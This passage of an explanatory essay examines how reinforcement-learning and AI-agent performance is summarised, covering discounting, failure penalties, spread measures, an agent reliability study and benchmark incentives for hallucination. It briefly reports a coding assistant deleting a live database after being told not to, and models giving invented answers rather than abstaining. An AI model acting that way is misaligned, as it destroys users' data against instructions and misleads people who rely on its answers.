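Discounting can reverse a ranking even when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 200 steps to do it, while a hasty policy succeeds 60% of the time in 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after t steps counts for 0.99^t of its face value. The expected returns are

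careful: 0.90 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.90 × 0.134 = 0.12

hasty: 0.60 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.60 × 0.605 = 0.36.

The hasty policy scores three times as high as the careful one. The careful policy would score higher only if the discount factor exceeded about 0.9973.

| Discount factor | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The discounted returns of 0.12 and 0.36 are the right numbers if every step has a 1% chance of ending the episode early, for example because a battery may die. The careful policy then gets through 200 steps only 13% of the time, and its discounted return is its true success rate. Discounting is also right for money, because a delayed payment is worth less. If neither applies, the discount is a preference for speed that the user may not share.

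Researchers often choose the discount factor for other reasons, and 0.99 is a common choice. Wolf used it to favor long-term rewards. But each step in that simulation is a year and episodes can last 600 steps, so a reward in year 600 counts for about a quarter of a percent as much as an immediate one.

Discounting distorts published results less than these figures suggest, because many papers train on discounted rewards but report undiscounted sums. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), for example, uses a discount factor of 0.99 in training and plots undiscounted totals in its return curves. Discounting doesn't distort the reported figure in such cases, but it may still have taught the agent to be hasty.

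### Dead ends and the price of failure

The argument so far has been about badly chosen rewards. A stronger claim is that some tasks call for maximizing the probability of success, with cost secondary.

In the stochastic shortest path problem, the standard problem in automated planning, every action has a cost, and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld drop that assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012). They allow dead ends, which are states from which the agent can never reach the goal and where it keeps incurring costs forever. If every policy has some chance of ending up in a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

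One remedy is to rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues suggest this for planning an ascent of Everest, because climbers may place infinite value on their lives. Among tied policies, they choose the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach the summit.

Their other remedy is to assign failure a finite penalty. Suppose someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there. An ordinary flight with a layover would be far cheaper, but they might miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the sensible choice, even though its success rate is lower.

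A small example shows how the remedies are related. One route always reaches the goal and costs 100. The other costs 10 but fails 1% of the time. If failure has a penalty of D, the expected costs are

sure route: 100

risky route: 10 + 0.01 × D.

The two routes are equally good when D is 9,000. The sure route is better above that, and the risky one below it. (If D is less than about 10.1, staying at home and taking the penalty is best.) Someone who ranks by goal probability takes the sure route whatever D is, and would do so even if it cost a million.

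Kolobov and colleagues prove that, in their setting, there is always a threshold for the failure penalty above which minimizing expected cost selects the same policies as ranking by the probability of reaching the goal and then by cost. Below the threshold, expected cost may not distinguish a reliable policy from an unreliable one. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, the first action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second's, so a report of expected cost would not show that one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 100%.

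Assigning a penalty to failure also takes some care. Suppose the penalty is 100, and a state's only action costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly worse than a dead end, although success is still possible. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent give up and accept the penalty whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least as high.

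They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say that it is usually easy to guess. On their benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was also best by goal probability, and finding it was at least ten times faster than ranking policies by goal probability directly. So a planner who cares only about success may still have good reason to use expected costs.

A reported expected cost depends on the size of the penalty, which the planner may have picked for convenience. The risky route in the example has an expected cost of 110 with a penalty of 10,000 and 10,010 with a penalty of 1,000,000, even though both penalties lead to the same choice. Its success rate is 99% in both cases.

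However, putting success strictly first violates the continuity axiom from the previous section. A person who does so prefers a success that uses few resources to one that uses many, and prefers either to a failure. But they would rather have the second kind of success for certain than gamble between the first kind and failure, however small the chance of failure. Few people behave this way. Climbers who placed infinite value on their lives would not go up Everest at all, and the model can't represent the choice to stay home, because it counts staying home and dying as equal failures to reach the summit.

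Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects to both remedies. Always maximizing the chance of success can be too cautious, and it is unclear what failure rate a given penalty will produce. Otsubo proposes capping the probability of failure and minimizing cost within the cap. If the cap is 1%, the risky route in the example is allowed and has the lower cost. If the cap is 0.5%, the best plan is to toss a fair coin between the two routes, which fails 0.5% of the time and costs about 55 on average. The operator can then state the failure rate in advance, which they couldn't do from a penalty of 8,000 or 10,000 alone.

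Planning researchers still state aims in this form. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) start from requirements such as reaching a target, or avoiding forbidden states, with a probability above a given level. They then ask how many disturbances, such as gusts of wind that push a drone off course, it takes to bring a policy below that level. In one small example, the policy must reach the goal more than 40% of the time. One disturbance can't make it miss that requirement even in the worst case, but two can. This calculation needs a pass/fail threshold, which an average cost provides only if someone adds a limit.

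### Winning by half a point

The rules of a game set a yes-or-no aim. In Go, two players compete to surround territory, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The margin didn't affect the reward, so the program would give up points to make a win more likely. In 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point.

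Suppose a program is ahead and has two moves to choose from. An aggressive move wins by 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. A quiet move wins by 2 points 99% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The expected margins are

aggressive: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25

quiet: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.93.

In a hypothetical example, a program that maximizes its expected margin plays an aggressive move and loses five times as often as it would with a safer one. The expected margin is therefore the wrong summary for a tournament.

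The chance of winning is less informative when it is close to 0% or 100%. Once a program is certain to win, a good move and a wasteful one leave it with the same chance of winning, so it may play wasteful moves for the rest of the game. In handicap games, where the weaker player gets extra stones at the start, the stronger side may begin in a position that looks lost whatever it does. People who study their games with a program also want to know which moves lose points, even if those moves don't lose the game.

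David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, gave handicap play and human analysis as his reasons for adding a score term in 2019. KataGo still gets most of its utility from winning, but it also gets a smaller amount that rises with the margin and levels off at large margins. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, giving up one percentage point of winning chances lowers expected utility by 0.02, so the program does it only if the extra points add more than that. This is closer to the finite penalty for failure than to a strict ranking by success. The same difficulty arises in comparing policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, because their success rates can differ only slightly.

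### Where the threshold comes from

The main objection to the success rate is that many tasks, unlike Go, have no rule that determines what counts as success, so the definition may be arbitrary.

Malagón and colleagues, for example, study continual learning, in which one agent learns a series of tasks and should not forget the early ones. Their tasks include variants of the Atari games *Space Invaders*, where a trained agent scores several hundred points, and *Freeway*, where it scores between about 8 and 20. Success rates put all of these tasks on a common scale from 0 to 1, and their sampling error is easy to calculate, but neither game comes with a definition of success.

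For each game variant, they therefore set the threshold at 90% of the average final return of the methods they were comparing. Their stated aim was to give strong methods a high success rate and weaker ones a low rate. With this threshold, a method's success rate depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose three methods always score 400, 300 and 250. The average is about 317, the threshold is 285, and the third method has a success rate of 0%. If a fourth method that always scores 100 is added, the average falls to 262.5 and the threshold to about 236. The third method's success rate then rises to 100%, although the method itself hasn't changed.

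The thresholds are plausible. The lowest one for *Space Invaders* is about 341, and an agent that acts at random scores 148. Malagón and colleagues also publish the values, so later researchers can use them as fixed targets. But they describe the average as covering eight methods while their main results list six, which makes the thresholds hard to reconstruct. Their method's clearest lead over the runner-up is in *Freeway*, with a success rate of 94% against 81%. On a set of robot tasks with a built-in success test, it was 42% against 41%, with a very wide spread. The success rates alone can't rule out that the choice of threshold produced the lead in *Freeway*, though they don't show that it did.

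The reply is to take the threshold from the user's need and fix it before testing anything. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle, drive or take the train. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. The train takes 37 minutes door to door if it is on time, which happens 90% of the time. If it is late, it has a 90% chance of turning up within the next three minutes, so the chance of arriving within 40 minutes is

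0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%.

A commuter who wants the shortest average journey should drive, but one whose boss expects them within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time can meet that requirement by taking the train. The boss sets the 40-minute limit, so it doesn't depend on which routes the commuter compares. Cycling would always succeed if the limit were 45 minutes, but nobody can raise it just to make cycling look better.

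A deadline makes planning harder. Randour and colleagues explain that the policy with the lowest expected time can be based on the current situation alone, while the policy with the best chance of meeting a deadline may also have to account for the time already spent. Finding that policy can take far more computation. Scoring finished journeys is still easy, because a tester only has to check each one against the deadline.

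A fixed limit is often sharper than the need it represents. A boss who expects people within 40 minutes will probably overlook a journey of 41 minutes and object to one of 71, but the success rate counts both as failures. Reporting the success rate at 40, 50 and 60 minutes would distinguish the two. With enough limits, the report would show the whole distribution of journey times.

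## The case for reporting the spread of outcomes

People who favor reporting the spread want to show readers the whole distribution of outcomes, or at least the worst ones. They argue that very different sets of outcomes can produce the same average return or success rate, and that these differences matter to anyone who relies on the policy.

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy cooks a perfect breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one day a week. Another cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. If a perfect breakfast scores 10, a burnt one 0 and the slightly worse one 8.5, both policies have an expected return of 8.5, as would infinitely many other distributions of scores. Most people would probably choose the second policy, but they couldn't tell the two apart from expected return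 alone.

The spread affects a comparison only if it differs between policies. A faulty sensor that adds the same random error to every reward widens every policy's distribution equally, but a random starting position may hardly affect one policy and make another fall over.

### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Flageat and colleagues propose replacing the expected return with a lower confidence bound, a formula they take from Bayesian optimization:

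lower confidence bound = average return − α × spread.

The user chooses α according to how much they dislike variation. At α = 0 the bound is just the average return.

One measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between each return and the median return. For returns of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 30, the median is 6 and the distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 24, so the MAD is 1. Replacing the 30 with 3,000 would not change the MAD.

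The study compared four training methods on simulated robots. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. ES (evolution strategies) improves a policy by trying random changes to its network, and R-ES is a version that also rewards a small spread. Each method produced ten policies, and each policy ran for 256 episodes. These are the results for Ant, a four-legged robot, with random starting positions.

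| Method | MAD | Bound at α = 0 | Bound at α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.70 | 7,269 | 3,646 |
| ES | 0.31 | 5,306 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 0.11 | 5,156 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 0.74 | 4,796 | 2,394 |

(Each figure is a trimmed average over the ten policies, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

With an α of 2,000, SAC drops from first place to third and R-ES rises from third to first. But that α is extreme. SAC's average return is 2,113 points higher than that of R-ES, and its MAD is only 1.59 points higher, so R-ES ranks above SAC only for a user who would give up more than 1,300 points of average return to reduce the MAD by one point.

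The ranking can also change at a modest α if the standard deviation measures the spread. With α = 2 and random errors in the robot's actions, R-ES scores 4,674 and SAC 3,523, although SAC has the higher average. With random starting positions, SAC still scores higher, with 5,722 to R-ES's 5,115.

SAC's bound in that last comparison implies a standard deviation of about 770, roughly 450 times its MAD. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is only about 1.5 times the MAD. SAC's policies must therefore have earned nearly the same return in most episodes and a very different one in a few. Those few returns were probably low, since SAC's median return was higher than its mean.

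MAD is a poor measure of the problem in the breakfast example. If all the unburnt breakfasts are equally good, the first robot has a MAD of 0, and the bound equals its average return whatever α is. Flageat and colleagues chose MAD because a few odd episodes can distort other measures when the sample is small. That is sensible if the odd episodes are flukes, but not if they are the failures the user is worried about.

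The same weakness appears with policies A and B on the larger lake. As before, A falls in during 5% of episodes, with a penalty of 30, and B runs out of time in 30%, with a penalty of 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.55 | +0.40 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 6.76 | 0.92 |

Flageat and colleagues suggest the interquartile range, the distance from the 25th percentile to the 75th, as an alternative that gives a better idea of the worst cases. Here, however, it penalizes only B, which never falls in, so the bound would rank A above B with any α above 0.475. The standard deviation does reflect A's falls, but it counts unusually good episodes against a policy as much as unusually bad ones.

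### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average outcome over the worst x% of episodes. For policy A, the worst 5% of episodes are all falls, so its CVaR at 5% is −30. For policy B, they are all time-outs, so its CVaR at 5% is −1.

The worst 10% of A's episodes are half falls and half successes, which gives

(0.05 × (−30) + 0.05 × 1) / 0.10 = −14.5.

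| Share of episodes included | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | −30 | −1 |
| Worst 10% | −14.5 | −1 |
| Worst 50% | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| All | −0.55 | +0.40 |

B is better in every row, so CVaR agrees with expected reward. The two disagree if the penalty for a fall is only 5. Policy A then has the higher expected reward, 0.70 compared with 0.40 for B, but its CVaR at 5% is −5, compared with −1 for B. B has the higher CVaR for any share smaller than 15%. A user would choose A if they could tolerate an occasional loss of 5, and B otherwise.

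CVaR at 5% depends only on the worst 5% of episodes. A policy that fell in 20% of episodes would have the same CVaR as policy A, −30, despite falling four times as often.

### Averages across games

Comparisons of training algorithms involve two more kinds of spread. Running the same algorithm again from a new random start can produce a better or worse policy, and an algorithm may do well on some tasks and badly on others. Until 2021, most papers reported only a mean or median score over a set of tasks, often Atari video games.

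Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticized both the mean and the median as summaries of scores across games. Scores on Atari games are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. Two of the algorithms they examined scored above 50 on *James Bond*. A score of 50 on one game in a set of 55 adds 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as going from random play to human level on all of them. The median has the opposite fault, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

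"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm scores 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 2 and 50 on eight games. The mean is 6.95, the median is 0.9 and the interquartile mean is 0.875. If the 0.1 and 0.5 both fell to 0, the median would still be 0.9, but the interquartile mean would drop to 0.75.

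The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms when a few huge scores would otherwise determine the result. It is unsuitable for judging safety because it discards the worst quarter of scores. It would give policy A a perfect score of 1 and policy B 0.8 on the lake episodes.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended performance profiles to show what an average leaves out. A profile plots, for every score τ, the share of training runs that scored higher than τ, averaged over the games. The height of the curve at τ is the success rate when τ is the pass mark, and the curve crosses 50% at the median score.

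If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better at every pass mark, and there is no need to choose an average. This rarely happens with many games. The lake policies' curves cross too. B's is higher for pass marks between −30 and −1, because B never scores below −1, and A's is higher for pass marks between −1 and 1.

Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published results on 55 Atari games and found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the summary used. The algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at pass marks of twice human level or more, and worse below that. Recent algorithms had generally improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. Some accepted rankings also looked doubtful. C51's profile largely overlapped with that of the older DQN trained with a newer optimizer, although researchers had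 considered C51 substantially better than DQN.

According to Tanaka and Mahmood's *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a confidence interval around the interquartile mean is now one of the most popular ways to report uncertainty. They object that many papers report nothing more. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add training runs, even though performance still varies just as much from run to run.

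One study trained two algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. The failures formed a separate cluster near zero, more than one standard deviation from the mean.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the distance from the 5th percentile to the 95th, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. This is easy to read, but they acknowledge that the choice of the middle 90% has no theoretical basis. A disaster in 4% of training runs would not affect this measure.

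A small spread isn't always good. One comparison of four algorithms on 48 tasks excluded 27 tasks from the average spread because at least one algorithm had hardly learned them, and training runs that all fail look very consistent. A large spread can also be unimportant. On five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow had similar spreads, 17% and 14%, but Rainbow is the better choice because its 5th percentile averaged 49% of the scoring range, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged only 28%.

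### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University report more than an average for language-model agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each model five times on every task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

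Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, with changed data formats, and with reworded instructions, each relative to normal accuracy |
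| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures; the Brier score, which covers both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

The metric closest to the spread of outcomes is outcome consistency. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

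(2p − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.) The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

Over five attempts at a task, a model that always succeeds or always fails has a consistency score of 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five scores only 0.04. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04.

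Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Many still did worse when the instructions were reworded, although they coped well with faulty tools.

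Recent models' stated confidence was noticeably closer to their actual success rate, and they broke noticeably fewer rules. But on GAIA they became no better at identifying which particular tasks they had failed, and some of the newest became worse.

The gap between accuracy and reliability partly reflects how the metrics work. A model that fails every attempt has perfect outcome consistency. If its successor succeeds three times out of five on every task, accuracy rises from 0% to 60% but consistency falls from 1 to 0.04, even though the successor is better. Most models also scored close to the maximum for handling faulty tools and changed data formats, so those two metrics, which make up two ninths of the overall score, had little room to rise. The finding is good evidence that accurate agents are still erratic, but weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving.

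### Why safety is not in the overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Including that in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

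They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures, for which the target is about one per billion flight hours. Their opening examples include a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to. Few database owners would accept such a loss in exchange for better consistency.

However, the safety score is also an expected value, so it has the same problem that separating it was meant to solve. A catastrophe in 1% of tasks gives the same score as a low-severity violation in 4%. The severity scale also stops at 1, so deleting a company's database can count for at most four times as much as a minor breach. Reporting how often violations occur and how severe they are is more informative than reporting only the product of the two. Average severity can still mix one disaster with many trivial errors,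 so the study's separate counts of low-, medium- and high-severity violations are more useful. On τ-bench, high-severity violations were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common problem.

### Too many numbers, or the wrong utility

Researchers who have more metrics to choose from have more chances to pick a flattering one. If two agents were equally good and the twelve metrics were unrelated, each agent would almost certainly score higher on at least one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that more sophisticated statistics can be abused in new ways, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

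A single reported number can mislead when papers compute it differently. The paper introducing CURL, an Atari algorithm, used a scoring method based on the maximum score, while a rival called DER had used the score at the end of training. CURL appeared to be better, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER did far better than CURL's published result. They recommend that papers publish the result of every training run so that anyone can recompute the summary, and they released their own results.

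A second complaint is that the weights are subjective. Someone has to choose the share of episodes in CVaR, the severity of a leaked address, or the value of α. Flageat and colleagues see this as an advantage, since applications differ in how much variation they can tolerate. They add that α plays no part in training, so users can set it after seeing the results. This helps a user choosing a robot, but it would also let the developer of R-ES choose an α at which R-ES wins.

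Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics and equal weights are subjective choices, and let users change them. The owner of a brainstorming tool, for example, could leave out consistency, because the tool should not give the same ideas every time. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Another limitation is that they turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

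Defenders of expected utility raise the hardest objection, which is that a well-chosen utility already includes any aversion to risk. Someone who hates burnt eggs might give a perfect breakfast a utility of 1, a burnt one 0 and the steady robot's breakfast 0.95. The erratic robot then has an expected utility of 0.85 and the steady robot 0.95, so the steady robot ranks higher without a separate penalty for spread.

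A separate penalty for spread can even lead to absurd choices. If a burnt breakfast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 10, a robot that burns breakfast every day has an average of 0 and no spread. A robot that burns it half the time and cooks it perfectly otherwise has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so at α = 2 its lower confidence bound is 5 − 2 × 5 = −5. The robot that always burns breakfast ranks higher, though it is never better and half the time is much worse. No utility that favors perfect breakfasts over burnt ones could give that ranking.

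This is a strong argument against using the lower confidence bound to make the final choice, but a much weaker one against publishing the distribution. Readers with different utilities can each calculate their own average utility from the full set of returns, but not from the average return alone.

Utility assigned to single episodes also fails to distinguish the two agents that succeed 60% of the time, because both have the same expected utility if the tasks are equally important. But an operator can find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those to a person, while the other agent's failures could occur on any task. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in reply to the claim that agents will become reliable on their own as models improve. They say the claim is true of an agent that never fails, but that current agents are far from that.

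## Whether every success and every failure counts the same

A success rate weights all successes equally and all failures equally. Supporters of expected reward object to both. Equal weighting of failures is easiest to test in question answering, where a wrong answer and no answer both count as failures, yet most people would much rather have no answer than a false one.

### Why a guess beats a blank

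Language models often make something up when they don't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual right-or-wrong grading encourages this. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention (declining to answer) both score 0.

They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. The model doesn't know which answer the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one. So some answer has a chance above zero of being right, and its expected score equals that chance. Abstaining scores 0, so some guess has a higher expected score however unsure the model is. Someone who has no idea of a stranger's birthday should name a date, which earns 1/365 of a point on average and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

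Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that can search the web still gains by guessing whenever the search turns up nothing useful. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked use this kind of grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

The proof concerns the best way to score points. The further claim that benchmarks cause models to invent things depends on developers choosing between models by their scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would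 pick o4-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

### Stating the price of an error

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. They instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. That penalty equals the odds at the target, so by the break-even rule, answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right is greater than t.

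| Confidence target | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The new part is applying the idea to mainstream benchmarks and telling the model the penalty. If the model doesn't know the penalty, one that answers more readily scores higher when the penalty turns out to be small, and a more cautious one scores higher when it turns out to be large, so no imperfect model can be best in general. If the model knows the penalty, it can adjust its caution to match, so a single model could in principle be best at every penalty level.

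The *Nature* article also tests whether the new scoring would reward developers for reducing errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each given a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of 0, where there is no reason to abstain, the model used the comparison to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

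### AA-Omniscience

One benchmark already charges for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models must answer from memory, without tools. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

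Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This is a penalty of 1, or a confidence target of 50%. The index runs from −100 to 100.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (on its high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest index, at 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues define a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of all questions, and its index was about −10. Grok 4's rate was 64%, which makes 39% wrong answers and an index close to zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was wrong on about 31%, as calculated from its index.

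Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it is rare in practice, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

Whether it is a flaw at all depends on what happens to an unanswered question. If a person was going to answer every question anyway, a model that always abstains leaves things as they were, and 0 is the right score for it. The other 33 models would then be worse than having no model. But if nobody else is available, silence has a cost too. Suppose each unanswered question costs half a point. The program that never answers would then score −50, well below GPT-5 at about −16. Claude 4.1 Opus would lose its lead as well, with about −12 to Grok 4's −11. (These figures treat partially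 correct answers as unanswered.)

Scores have risen since. The blog Live in the Future reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%. That implies wrong answers to 37% of questions and an index of about 20, so a program that never answers would now score far below it. The blog gives Claude Opus 4.7 a hallucination rate of 36%, which means it would need an accuracy of only 41% to match GPT-5.5's index. These figures are second-hand and not a full ranking, but they suggest that knowing more still didn't necessarily mean guessing less.

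### Whether models respond to the penalty

AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that knew the exact penalty for a wrong answer might behave differently.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximize their expected score. The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points a question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

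The four models in the *Nature* test did abstain more as the stated target rose. The questions tested recall of obscure facts rather than problem solving, and the prompt stated the confidence below which the model should abstain, so either difference could explain the better result. But without the safeguard, all four still abstained far too little and scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

A rise in abstention may also come from the wording rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). With a stated target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage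 points, although a higher target should raise it. Without the line, the same increase in target lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the rule because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. The prompt gave the model a candidate answer, stated that it was, say, 80% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model following the rule would give that answer when the target is 50% and withhold it when the target is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Poor estimates therefore can't fully explain the failure, at least for models this small. Larger models can fail in the other direction. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the stated target was only 10%.

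Developers can also train a model to be cautious instead of asking it to be. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, using a different penalty for errors in each training run. They then scored each model under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged a reward of 0.837 per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.559 when the penalty was 20, but the model trained with a penalty of 20 had stopped answering altogether. On a harder set of mathematics problems, with a larger model, a training penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained on about a third of the problems.

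No single model was best at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues hope that a model could in principle achieve this by reading the penalty from the prompt. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, it responded only weakly to the penalty and didn't match the models specialized for each one.

Another option is to filter the model's answers without changing the model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer from Qwen3-14B was likely to be right. On the trivia questions it was built for, the selector accepted 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own confidence accepted 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the selector scored higher than the filter but lower than abstaining on every question would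 have. Anyone relying on such a selector would need to test it on their own questions.

### When successes have different prices

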